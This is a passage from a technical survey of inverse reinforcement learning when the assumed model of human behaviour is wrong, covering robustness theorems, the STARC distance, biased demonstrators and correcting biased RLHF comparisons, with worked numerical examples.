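Suppose the commuter takes the better action on 90 per cent of mornings and the worse one on the rest, however much is at stake. This satisfies the condition. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and fixes the reward for a service at 0, infers rewards of 2.75 for riding a sound bicycle and −1.10 for riding a worn one, when the true values are 4 and 1. Under the inferred rewards, the optimal policy is still to ride when the bicycle is sound and have it serviced when it is worn. But for a commuter who starts with a worn bicycle, the inferred rewards rank always riding below always paying for a service, when under the true rewards it is better.

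The ranking fails because no single β fits the commuter's choices. To match the 90 per cent, β would have to be 0.69 when the bicycle is sound and 3.66 when it is worn. The theorem allows β to be wrong, and even to depend on the reward function, but requires β to be the same in every state.

A demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model can violate even the weaker condition. Suppose a driver can take a route worth 10 or continue to a junction with two routes worth 9.9 each. With β = 1, having two routes to choose from raises the value of continuing to 10.59, so the driver continues 64 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the routes worth 9.9 are better than the route worth 10.

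The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification. At best, a learner that uses it can infer only which actions are optimal under the reward. If the demonstrator's behaviour differs from what the model predicts for the true reward, but the model can still explain it with another reward, the learner will infer the wrong set of optimal actions.

### The cautious courier

Skalse and Abate leave models such as prospect theory to later work, so they do not draw out what their theorems imply about risk. The courier usually takes the motorway, although the shortcut is faster on average (27 minutes against 30). The courier's most likely action is therefore not the optimal one, and the Boltzmann model's guarantee fails. A learner can then infer a reward whose optimal policy is wrong, as the observer did with the 58-minute penalty for long trips.

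The guarantee therefore doesn't cover even slight caution. If the courier gave the longest possible time a weight of only 0.01, the shortcut would count as 27.6 minutes and the courier would usually take it. On these two roads, the learner would correctly infer that the shortcut is better. But the guarantee has to hold for every reward, including one that makes the motorway count as 27.3 minutes. The courier would then usually take the motorway, although the shortcut would still be better on average.

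If every road has a fixed travel time, the courier's caution has no effect and the guarantee holds again. "Optimal" here means having the highest expected return, so caution counts as an error in the theorem even if the courier would defend it.

### Measuring how wrong a reward is

Equivalence is a blunt standard, because a reward that is slightly wrong fails it just as a disastrous one does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace it with the STARC distance, short for "standardised reward comparison". It works as follows:

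1. Among all the rewards that differ from the given one only by potential shaping and by redistribution between next states, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its length (the square root of that sum), so that scale no longer matters.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and halve the straight-line distance between the two results.

For example, suppose someone picks one of three drinks each day, and the choice has no effect on the next day. Tea has a reward of 2, coffee 1 and water 0. The first step subtracts the average, which gives 1, 0 and −1, and the second rescales these to 0.71, 0 and −0.71. The table shows the distance from this reward to some others.

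| Tea | Coffee | Water | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 102 | 101 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate call 0.5 very large and compare it to the distance between unrelated rewards, but by their formula, rewards at right angles to each other are 0.71 apart. Two rewards can be 0.5 apart when they differ only in the order of the second and third choices, or when one of them ranks all policies equally.

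The distance is useful because it limits the harm from acting on the wrong reward. If a machine changes its policy because the inferred reward favours the change, the loss in true expected return is at most

U × (best possible return − worst possible return) × STARC distance,

where U is a constant. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some change that looks like an improvement would do real damage. The 2024 definition of robustness requires the inferred reward to be within a distance ε of the true one, instead of exactly equivalent to it.

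### Small errors in the observed policy

Skalse and Abate prove that a model that predicts almost the right behaviour is not guaranteed to lead to almost the right reward if the model is *continuous*, meaning that a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy. Both the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are continuous.

A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes tea 50.5 per cent of the time if tea is better than coffee by 0.02, and 49.5 per cent of the time if coffee is better by 0.02. The two rewards are at the maximum distance of 1, but an error of one percentage point, whether from a wrong model or too few observations, is enough to confuse them.

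This problem seems to concern only people who hardly care which option they get. Skalse and Abate show that requiring the reward function to have a certain size does not solve it, because potential shaping can make the rewards large without affecting any choice. Knowing that the person has a real preference would help. If the rewards for tea and coffee differ by at least one point, the person takes tea either at least 73 per cent or at most 27 per cent of the time, so an error of one percentage point cannot reverse the inferred preference.

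### Small errors in the discount rate

In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies if the discount rate is wrong. Their 2024 paper shows that even a nearly correct rate may not give a similar ranking of policies, as they had earlier presumed it would. If the assumed discount rate differs from the true one at all, no model that is unaffected by potential shaping can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. This result applies to all three standard models, in every environment where actions influence what happens next.

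Skalse and Abate explain the result with three states, where an agent can go from the first to the last directly or through the middle one. For a numerical example, suppose a saver can decline a financial plan, for a reward of 0, or accept it and receive one reward now and another next year. The saver discounts with γ = 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.91. The observer does not know the rewards, and two possibilities are as follows.

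| Plan | Reward now | Reward next year | Value at γ = 0.90 | Value at γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | −89.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Loan | 90.5 | −100 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In both cases, the plan is worth 0.5 to the saver, who accepts it 62 per cent of the time if β = 1, so the observer cannot tell the two cases apart. But at the observer's discount rate, accepting is better under one reward and declining is better under the other, so the distance between the two rewards is 1. No single inferred reward can be closer than 0.5 to both, which gives the figure in the theorem.

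Measuring the distance at the saver's own rate does not help. The observer might infer that the saver pays 90.5 now and receives 100 next year. This plan is worth 0.5 at the observer's rate of 0.91, so it fits the behaviour perfectly, but at the saver's rate of 0.90 it is worth −0.5 and the saver should decline it.

The smaller the error in the discount rate, the larger the rewards must be for it to have the same effect. If the rates differed by 0.0001, next year's reward would have to be about 10,000. The theorem allows this because it places no limit on rewards. If the observer knew that next year's reward was between −10 and 10, an error of 0.01 in the rate could change the plan's value by at most 0.1, which would matter only when the saver was close to indifferent.

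### Small errors in the transition probabilities

The same thing happens if the observer is wrong about the transition probabilities. A bet that wins 90 with probability 0.1 and loses 10 otherwise is worth 0 on average. The opposite bet, which loses 90 with probability 0.1 and wins 10 otherwise, is also worth 0 on average. If the probability is actually 0.11, the first bet is worth 1 and the second −1. A demonstrator who believes the probability is 0.1 treats both bets the same, and an observer who assumes 0.11 cannot tell which of the two opposite rewards is true. Skalse and Abate prove that if these probabilities are even slightly wrong, no model that depends only on average rewards can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

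Demonstrators act on the probabilities they believe. If the observer assumes that those beliefs are correct and allows any reward, the guarantee no longer applies even when a courier thinks that jams happen 11 per cent of the time and the true rate is 10 per cent.

### When a small error in the model does little harm

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, and their learner picks the parameters that make the observed actions most probable. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the error in the model by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average, over the demonstrator's actions, of

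log(true probability of the action / predicted probability of the action).

If someone drinks tea on 75 per cent of mornings and the model, given the true reward, predicts 70 per cent, the divergence is 0.006.

The paper's first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, a demonstrator can differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small divergence and still cause a large error in what the learner infers. The proof uses a demonstrator who is much more likely than the model predicts to take exactly the recorded actions, while the probabilities of all other actions hardly change. The paper puts the squared error above half of the largest possible squared distance. This figure is too high when the estimate is in the middle of a range, where the squared error can be at most a quarter of that maximum, but the error is still large.

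Such a demonstrator would have to strongly favour turning the wheel by 10.00 degrees while almost never turning it by 10.01. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and their second theorem excludes it by assuming that both the true and assumed policies are *strongly log-concave*. This means that, as the parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least c. On average, they then obtain

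squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × divergence.

With unlimited data, this bound follows from a short argument. The learner chooses the wrong parameters over the true ones only because they fit the behaviour better. They can improve the fit by at most the divergence, because no prediction can fit better than the true probabilities. Strong log-concavity means that the fit falls by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the best-fitting parameters. The squared distance between those parameters and the true ones is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence.

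The strength of this guarantee depends heavily on c. In the tea example, suppose θ is the reward of tea minus the reward of coffee, and the assumed model is Boltzmann with β = 1. If θ must lie between −3 and 3, c is about 0.045. With a divergence of 0.006, the theorem limits the error in θ to about 0.5, and the actual error is 0.25. If θ can lie between −10 and 10, 2/c rises from 44 to about 44,000. The bound is then useless, because when a choice is almost certain, observing it gives very little information about the exact size of the preference.

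Log-concavity can also fail for an ordinary demonstrator. In a small grid example from Hong and colleagues, the value of moving up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As θ rises, moving up becomes less attractive and then more attractive again, which log-concavity does not allow.

The assumption also rules out the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's results. If two sets of parameters gave the same policy, strong log-concavity would make every action more probable at their midpoint, and the probabilities would add up to more than 1. As stated, the assumption must hold in each state separately. Even the commuter with two unknown rewards violates it, because a single probability in each state cannot determine two numbers. The argument above only requires the condition to hold on average across states, but this weaker condition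 still rules out potential shaping.

Hong and colleagues apply their theorem to errors in the discount rate. If the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model with a discount rate γ\* and the observer assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)).

For two actions, rewards of at most 1 and rates of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound is 4.4, which is hundreds of times the divergence in the tea example. With rewards of 100, as in the saver's plans, it is 444. The bound shrinks to zero as the two rates approach each other, but only if the rewards have a fixed limit. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't limit the rewards, so the two results are consistent.

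### Tests with a single unknown number

Hong and colleagues tested whether small errors in the model do little harm in practice. In a grid task, simulated agents could head for a distant goal or settle for a nearer square worth 1. The observer knew everything except the goal's reward, which was 3. Some agents underestimated the 30 per cent chance of slipping in the wrong direction, and others discounted the future too heavily. In *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft, the observer had to infer the landing pad's position. Some simulated players misjudged the effect of their engines, and others had not finished learning the game. In all these tests, when the divergence was small, the error in the inferred reward or position was also small.

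They also collected games from ten people, who often crashed because they did not properly account for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and used it as the demonstrator. They then assumed a series of models, starting with a near-optimal player and mixing in more and more of the imitator. The inferred position became more accurate as the model approached the imitator.

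These results are encouraging, but the tests favoured the theory. Only one number was unknown, so different rewards were unlikely to explain the same behaviour. In the test with human data, each model was a blend of the starting model and the correct answer, so the series was certain to end with a perfect model. Researchers who improve a model of human behaviour can't move straight towards the correct answer in this way, and correcting one bias while ignoring another could make the inferred reward worse. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that, in simulations with several biases, wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model did much more harm than the biases themselves.

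### The dispute over distance

Skalse and Abate object to measuring errors by the squared distance between rewards. Multiplying a reward by a million can produce a very large distance, even though the new reward ranks policies the same way. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action are very close by this measure but lead to opposite choices. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward fits the data best, and for leaving it unclear when log-concavity holds.

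Hong and colleagues compared the parameters directly because people often infer a reward to use it in a new environment, and in some environments a tiny difference between two rewards causes a large difference in performance. Without knowing the new environment, one cannot bound that loss. They accept that a small change in a parameter can sometimes change the reward a great deal, and suggest that later work use better measures. Their measure is sensible for the landing pad, where it gives the error in metres.

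The STARC distance measures harm relative to what is at stake, so it can be large even when the harm is small. If tea is better than coffee by 0.02 points and the learner infers the opposite, the distance is 1, the worst possible, but the person loses only 0.02 points a day. This is why the theorem about small errors in the policy sounds more alarming than its main example is. The distance also depends on the environment and discount rate, so a reward at distance 0 may be wrong if either changes.

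### Worst cases and restricted rewards

All of Skalse and Abate's negative results describe the worst case. A model fails their test if a single pair of rewards breaks the condition, even if the condition holds for almost all other pairs. The theorems therefore show that a learner with a slightly wrong discount rate can make a large mistake, but not that it usually will. They also assume unlimited data, so they leave out the errors a real learner makes because its sample is small.

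One response is to restrict the set of rewards the learner considers. Skalse and Abate give the example of reward functions that reward only one particular step. The discount rate then has no effect on which policies are optimal, so assuming the wrong rate does no harm. More generally, the true reward may have a 95 per cent probability of belonging to some restricted set. If the model is robust within that set, a learner that considers only rewards in the set has at least a 95 per cent probability of finding a reward equivalent to the true one. Restricting the set does not weaken the positive results.

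It is hard to ensure that the set of allowed rewards contains the true one, but restricting the set can at least expose a wrong model. Suppose the observer who assumed the courier was risk neutral had also assumed that the courier's only motive was to avoid delay. No reward would then have fitted the record of trips, revealing that something was wrong. Adding a penalty for long trips allowed a reward to fit the record, which hid the error.

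### Assuming only a limit on mistakes

Another response is to assume less about the demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not specify how people make mistakes. They assume only a limit on how much expected return each demonstrator loses by not acting optimally. For a demonstrator with policy π and limit ε, they keep every reward for which

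best possible expected return − expected return of π ≤ ε.

The rewards that remain form the *feasible reward set*. With several demonstrators, the method keeps only the rewards that satisfy the condition for all of them, so each new demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

The same idea applies to the courier, who is not risk neutral. Taking the motorway on 80 per cent of trips gives an average of 29.4 minutes, 2.4 minutes more than always taking the shortcut. As before, let each minute carry a penalty of 1 and let L be a possible penalty for trips of more than an hour. The true value of L is 0.

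| Assumed limit on the average loss | Penalties that remain possible |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | exactly 30 |
| 1 minute | 17.5 to 80 |
| 2.4 minutes | 0 to 150 |

A limit of 2.4 minutes is just enough to keep the true reward in the set. The range is very wide because one can learn little from the record without knowing why the courier takes the motorway. With a limit of 1 minute, the set excludes the true reward.

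More demonstrators can narrow the range, even if none of them is close to optimal. Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible set comes close to the set for an optimal demonstrator if every seriously wrong reward is ruled out by at least one person's behaviour. This can happen when each person is good at a different part of the task. The theorem requires that no limit excludes the true reward and that some limits are nearly exact.

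They tested this on a grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew about only one portal. The error was the gap, under the inferred reward, between the best possible return and the return of the truly optimal policy. For their method, this gap fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. For a maximum-entropy method, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives higher rewards to whatever the demonstrators do most often.

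In another test, a small language model learned to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five tool calls for operations such as addition and division. Each of the five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The model ranked the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for the maximum entropy method and 50 per cent for guessing.

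The method still needs assumptions. A reward that is the same for every action always satisfies the conditions, as it did under the optimality model. To avoid it, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be much worse, which gives their method information that the maximum entropy method did not have. They acknowledge that the limits on people's losses may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with generous limits and gradually tightening them while checking how robust the results are. If the limits for several demonstrators contradict each other, no reward satisfies them all, so the mistake is obvious. With only the courier's record, however, a limit of 1 minute gives a plausible range of penalties and no sign that the true value lies outside it.

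## What experiments show when the model is wrong

Worst-case theorems show how badly a wrong model can mislead an observer, but not how often it does. Experiments can help answer that. When the demonstrator is simulated, researchers know the true reward and can measure the error in the inferred one, but the bias is one they invented. Real people have real biases, but researchers don't know their true reward unless they assign them a goal, usually by paying for points. Tung and colleagues simulated their users, so they could compare their learners with the truth. Singh and colleagues, who studied driving, and Kwon and colleagues, who studied cup stacking, observed real people and measured prediction and teamwork instead.

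### Simulated biases

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan start with an optimal planner, which finds the value of each state by repeating the update

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

They then create biased demonstrators by changing one part of this equation at a time.

| Part changed | Bias | What the demonstrator does |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise | Chooses better actions more often, but not always |
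| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Raises each probability to a power n, so a large n makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome) |
| Reward | Prospect-style bias | Values a gain r at log(1 + r) and gives losses a different weight |
| Sum of rewards | Extremal bias | Cares mostly about the highest single reward |
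| Discounting | Short-sightedness | Discounts the future too heavily, or looks only h steps ahead |

A positive ω makes the demonstrator optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. If the courier has an ω of −0.01 per minute, he treats the 10 per cent chance of a jam as 18.3 per cent and expects the shortcut to take 32.8 minutes. A courier who falsely believes that jams are common would expect the same time. But if a jam earned the courier a bonus, the pessimist would underestimate its probability.

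Chan, Critch and Dragan generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The observer knew the demonstrator's bias and saw up to 30 steps of behaviour. The researchers scored the observer by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. An observer that has learned nothing scores 4.16, and one that is certain and right scores 0.

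With enough data, every bias except the prospect-style one had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than optimal behaviour did. After 30 steps, optimism with ω = 3.16 was best. An illusion of control with n = 0.1, which despite its name makes outcomes seem almost equally likely, was second, and Boltzmann noise with β = 10 was third. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

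The prospect-style demonstrator plans optimally for a distorted reward, so there is little reason to expect its behaviour to be more informative. It also uses the true probabilities, so this result does not show how informative a demonstrator who follows cumulative prospect theory would be.

### Why biased behaviour can reveal more

Optimal behaviour often stays the same when the reward changes. One test used a five-by-five grid of ice with holes that carried a penalty of 10 and two squares with rewards between 0 and 4. In one case, the farther square was worth 4, and an optimal demonstrator made the long detour to it whether the nearer square was worth 1 or 0. A demonstrator who looked only five moves ahead settled for the nearer square if it was worth 1, but not if it was worth 0. An observer who knew about this short-sightedness could therefore tell which value the nearer square had.

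Optimism can help in a similar way. Near a hole, an optimal demonstrator moves away from it whichever square is worth more, while an optimistic one ignores the danger and heads for the better square. The optimist's move therefore reveals which square is worth more.

Noise in a person's choices can reveal how strong their preferences are. A person who always takes the better of two drinks shows only which one they prefer. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes the better drink 73 per cent of the time if it is better by one point and 88 per cent if it is better by two. Chan, Critch and Dragan prove that Boltzmann behaviour can exactly identify the reward in cases where optimal behaviour reveals nothing about it. Their proof assumes that the observer knows β.

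The same effect appeared in a driving simulation. A car had to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and the weight on keeping up its speed could take four values. The simulated driver planned three, five or seven steps ahead.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

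An observer who has learned nothing has a log loss of 1.386, so the driver with the most foresight revealed almost nothing. This driver merged between the two cars however much speed mattered. The more short-sighted drivers merged there if speed mattered little, but left the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. The similarity figures come from a separate method that started its search at the true reward, which made the task easier.

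### The cost of assuming Boltzmann rationality

Chan, Critch and Dragan then repeated the inference with an observer who assumed that every demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This mistaken assumption worsened the observer's estimate of the reward far more than any difference between the biases did. The estimate could even be worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour.

The short-sighted agent in the grid, for example, takes the nearer square because it cannot see the farther one, but the observer concludes that the farther square can't be worth much more. Suppose the squares are worth 1 and 4, and the observer starts with 25 equally likely pairs of rewards. If we ignore discounting and slips, a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10 would take the nearer square about once in ten trillion choices. The observer therefore assigns almost no probability to the true rewards, and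 its log loss rises from 3.2 to 32.5. With β = 1, the loss would rise only to 5.6, so much of the harm in this example comes from overconfidence, but even then the observer would have been more accurate if it had ignored the agent's choice.

This result is compatible with Hong and colleagues' finding that small errors in the model did little harm, because treating a short-sighted demonstrator as far-sighted is a large error. An approximate model of the bias also helped. In many cases, observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality, as did observers who mistook a demonstrator's limited planning horizon for heavy discounting.

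The observer can learn more from a biased demonstrator than from an optimal one only if it has a precise model of the bias. The simulated demonstrators also each had one constant bias, while people have several at once. Chan, Critch and Dragan suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, but they did not test this on anyone.

### Demonstrators who teach

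People may behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a person showing a robot whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, someone who is just walking chooses grass or pavement at random, while someone who is teaching the robot always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

Suppose the robot starts with no idea whether grass is allowed, and the person stays on the pavement. If the robot assumes the person is just walking, it gives grass a one in three chance of being allowed, but if it assumes the person is teaching, it rules grass out. A robot that wrongly assumes teaching is therefore more certain than the evidence justifies, while one that overlooks real teaching is less certain than it could be.

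Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds whenever the person and the robot share a goal. From best to worst, with ties possible, the combinations are:

1. a teacher and a robot that expects teaching;
2. a teacher and a robot that expects ordinary behaviour;
3. an ordinary demonstrator and a robot that expects ordinary behaviour;
4. an ordinary demonstrator and a robot that expects teaching.

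When the person is a teacher, a robot that expects a teacher does at least as well as one that expects ordinary behaviour, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. When the person is an ordinary demonstrator, the robot that expects ordinary behaviour does at least as well as the other, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth. The second pair does at least as well as the third because a teacher, by definition, helps a robot that expects ordinary behaviour at least as much as an ordinary demonstrator does. The proof assumes that each robot has an exact model of the person it expects.

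Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Participants moved through a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, and participants earned two cents a point. In half the conditions, participants were teaching: they knew that another person would learn from their path and that the learner's points would increase their own bonus. These participants often visited several safe colours and sometimes circled over them. The researchers had assigned the rewards, so they could check whether each robot picked the right one of the eight possible combinations of safe and penalised colours.

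As the theory predicts, the robot did worse when it wrongly expected people to teach than when it overlooked that they were teaching. But the robot that expected ordinary behaviour did slightly better than the one that expected teaching even with people who were trying to teach, although this difference was not statistically significant.

The robot that expected teaching did not beat the robot that used the ordinary model when real people taught them, partly because people taught in different ways. The ordinary model described 30 per cent of the teachers better than the teaching model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a mixture of both kinds of teacher, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 per cent. That was still higher than the other robot's accuracy, so real teachers must also have differed from the teaching model in ways the researchers had not identified.

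A model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring motives. Milli and Dragan give an example, restated here with nine couriers. Of the three who want to save money, two take a free road and one takes the motorway. Of the six who want to save time, two take the motorway and four take a toll road. Model A predicts exactly these proportions, while model B wrongly predicts that two thirds of the couriers who want to save time take the motorway. The observed choices are four times as probable under model A as under model B.

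An observer who thinks both motives are equally common sees a courier on the motorway. With model A, the observer infers a 50 per cent chance that this courier is in a hurry, and with model B 67 per cent, which is the true proportion. Model B does better only because its error cancels the observer's mistake about how common hurry is. If the observer knew that two thirds of couriers were in a hurry, model A would do better. A model that predicts badly may also still be good for inference if the details it gets wrong have nothing to do with motives.

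### Fitting β to the kind of feedback

Steering a robot through a task is usually harder than choosing between two recordings of it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an observer should estimate a separate β for each kind of feedback instead of always assuming β = 1.

In one experiment, simulated people on a grid with four colours of tile gave demonstrations, compared pairs of trajectories or stopped a robot partway along its path. To estimate β, the Boltzmann rationality parameter, the researchers assigned four known rewards and collected five pieces of feedback on each. The observer then used this β to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

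When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the estimated β worked about as well as the true one. Assuming too high a β did much more harm than too low a β. If someone chooses between options worth 9 and 10, the probability under the true reward that they take the worse one is 48 per cent with β = 0.1, 27 per cent with β = 1 and 0.7 per cent with β = 5. An observer who assumes a high β therefore treats a single mistake as strong evidence against the true reward.

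Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong β is harmless assumes unlimited data and allows a reward of any size. Ghosal and colleagues instead fixed the overall size of the reward and gave the observer very little data.

Estimating β also made up for some biases. Regret is 0 if the inferred reward leads to the best policy and 1 if it leads to one no better than random. For a demonstrator who was short-sighted and had the extremal bias, average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the estimated β and 0.05 for an observer who knew both biases. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the last two figures are not clearly different.

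Estimating β from known rewards did not improve reward inference for optimistic or pessimistic demonstrators, because the β that best described them varied from one reward to another. The Boltzmann model could describe an extremely short-sighted demonstrator almost perfectly, but this did not guarantee that the correct reward could be inferred, because many different rewards fitted equally well.

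β also affects whether an observer should ask for a demonstration or a comparison. A demonstration from a careful person (high β) is very informative because it singles out one path from a huge number. When the person is careless (low β), a demonstration is mostly noise, and a well-chosen comparison reveals more because it leaves out options that have little to do with the reward.

Ghosal and colleagues tested seven people, who steered through the grid with controls that sometimes slipped. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The computer estimated β from four of the rewards and inferred the fifth. Using the estimated β improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the computer chose which kind of feedback to ask for. The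 sample was very small, and the method requires people to pursue assigned goals before it can infer their own.

### How far ahead people look

The size of a bias may change from moment to moment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied this in two computer games. In one, 52 people crossed roads on foot within a 30-second limit. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway.

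The experiments started from adversarial IRL, the method Fu and colleagues used for the crawling ant. One neural network learns to tell recorded behaviour from simulated behaviour and also supplies the reward. Another learns to produce behaviour that the first classifies as recorded. The standard version assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future.

The new version trains several planners that use the same reward but add it up over different numbers of steps. On the highway, these planning horizons ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Another network learns which mixture of planners best matches people's actions in each state. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was correct in episodes not used for training.

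| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning depth throughout | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies between states | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copies actions without a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

A single limited depth produced most of the improvement in the road-crossing game, while letting the depth vary mattered more on the highway. Some of the improvement may come from the last step, which fits the mixture directly to people's actions, because the standard method has no such step. A program that simply copied actions still predicted best.

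The new model changed the predictions more than it changed the inferred rewards. The rewards inferred by the standard and new methods had a correlation of about 0.75 for road crossing and 0.86 for the highway, nearly as high as the correlation between two runs of the same method. The researchers knew how the games awarded points, but not what else the players cared about, so they could not tell which inferred reward was closer to the players' true reward.

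When another car was near on the highway, estimated planning depth changed more for people who described themselves as more impulsive (a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for their scores). However, the estimates of this change varied a lot between training runs. A direct test would put the same people under time pressure and check whether their estimated depth fell.

### Human and artificial demonstrations

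Many researchers test their methods on demonstrations from a trained program, which are easy to produce. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks to find out which design choices matter (*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*). Eight of the tasks used demonstrations from programs, and the other two used recordings of people opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand.

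The best design depended on whether the demonstrations came from programs or humans. Designs differed in how they turned D, the network's estimated probability that an action came from the demonstrator, into a reward for the learner. The formula log D − log(1 − D) gives 2.2 if D is 0.9 and −2.2 if D is 0.1. The formula −log(1 − D) gives 2.3 and 0.1, and its reward is never negative. After a correction for differences in episode length, the first formula worked best with demonstrations from programs and the second with human ones. With the human recordings of the door task, ignoring the demonstrator's actions and comparing only the states that the demonstrator and learner reached also worked better.

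Orsini and colleagues conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that a method chosen using artificial data may do badly with human data. They measured how well the agents performed the tasks, not whether the agents recovered the demonstrators' reward. Only two of the tasks used human demonstrations, so it is also unclear how far the preference for one formula extends.

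### Demonstrators who are still learning

People playing a new game usually improve with practice, but most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. They report no experiments.

Suppose an observer knows only that a learner's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The observer can do almost as well as the learner by copying the learner's previous action, but cannot generally learn how much the learner likes the other options. Someone who always watches thrillers may hate every other genre or like them all equally.

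The observer can learn more if it knows β and the person's choices approach Boltzmann choices based on the true reward. It can then treat the overall frequencies as if they came from a fixed policy, because early mistakes eventually make up only a small share of the record. Suppose the courier takes the shortcut on half of the first 100 trips and on 20 per cent of trips after that. With β = 0.5 per minute, the observer estimates the motorway's advantage at 1.2 minutes after 200 trips and 2.4 minutes after 1,000, compared with the correct figure of 2.8 minutes.

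### Giving less weight to biased comparisons

Developers who train language models on human comparisons usually assume the same β for every comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lowers β when a person's answer looks biased. Its main example is the "Linda problem", in which people read about a woman who was a politically active student. Most think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

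In their method, a language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the person's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. For example, with k = 10 and θ = 0.5, β is 0.98 if D is 0.1 and 0.02 if D is 0.9. If three people give the biased answer and one gives the correct answer, the correct one can still have the most influence. With the same β for all four, the majority would win.

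The largest test used questions designed to trigger 29 biases. The researchers trained a reward model on comparisons that mostly favoured the biased answer, then used it to train a small language model. Before this training, the language model answered correctly 42.4 per cent of the time.

| Biased comparisons for each correct one | Correct answers with β = 1 | Correct answers with adjusted β | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
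|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% | 1.48 |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% | 1.08 |

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two means in units of standard deviation, and researchers commonly call 0.8 large. Lowering β equally for all comparisons did not help. In a second test with only 21 questions, the improvement of 8.3 percentage points over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

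Horter and colleagues simulated these biased answers, rather than collecting them from people, by marking the biased option as the preferred one, and every question had a correct answer for comparison. The benefit also depended on how often the judge detected each bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points for biases it detected over 85 per cent of the time, but by no more than one point for those it detected less than 55 per cent of the time. Real people's mistakes may be harder to recognise, especially when the question has no correct answer.

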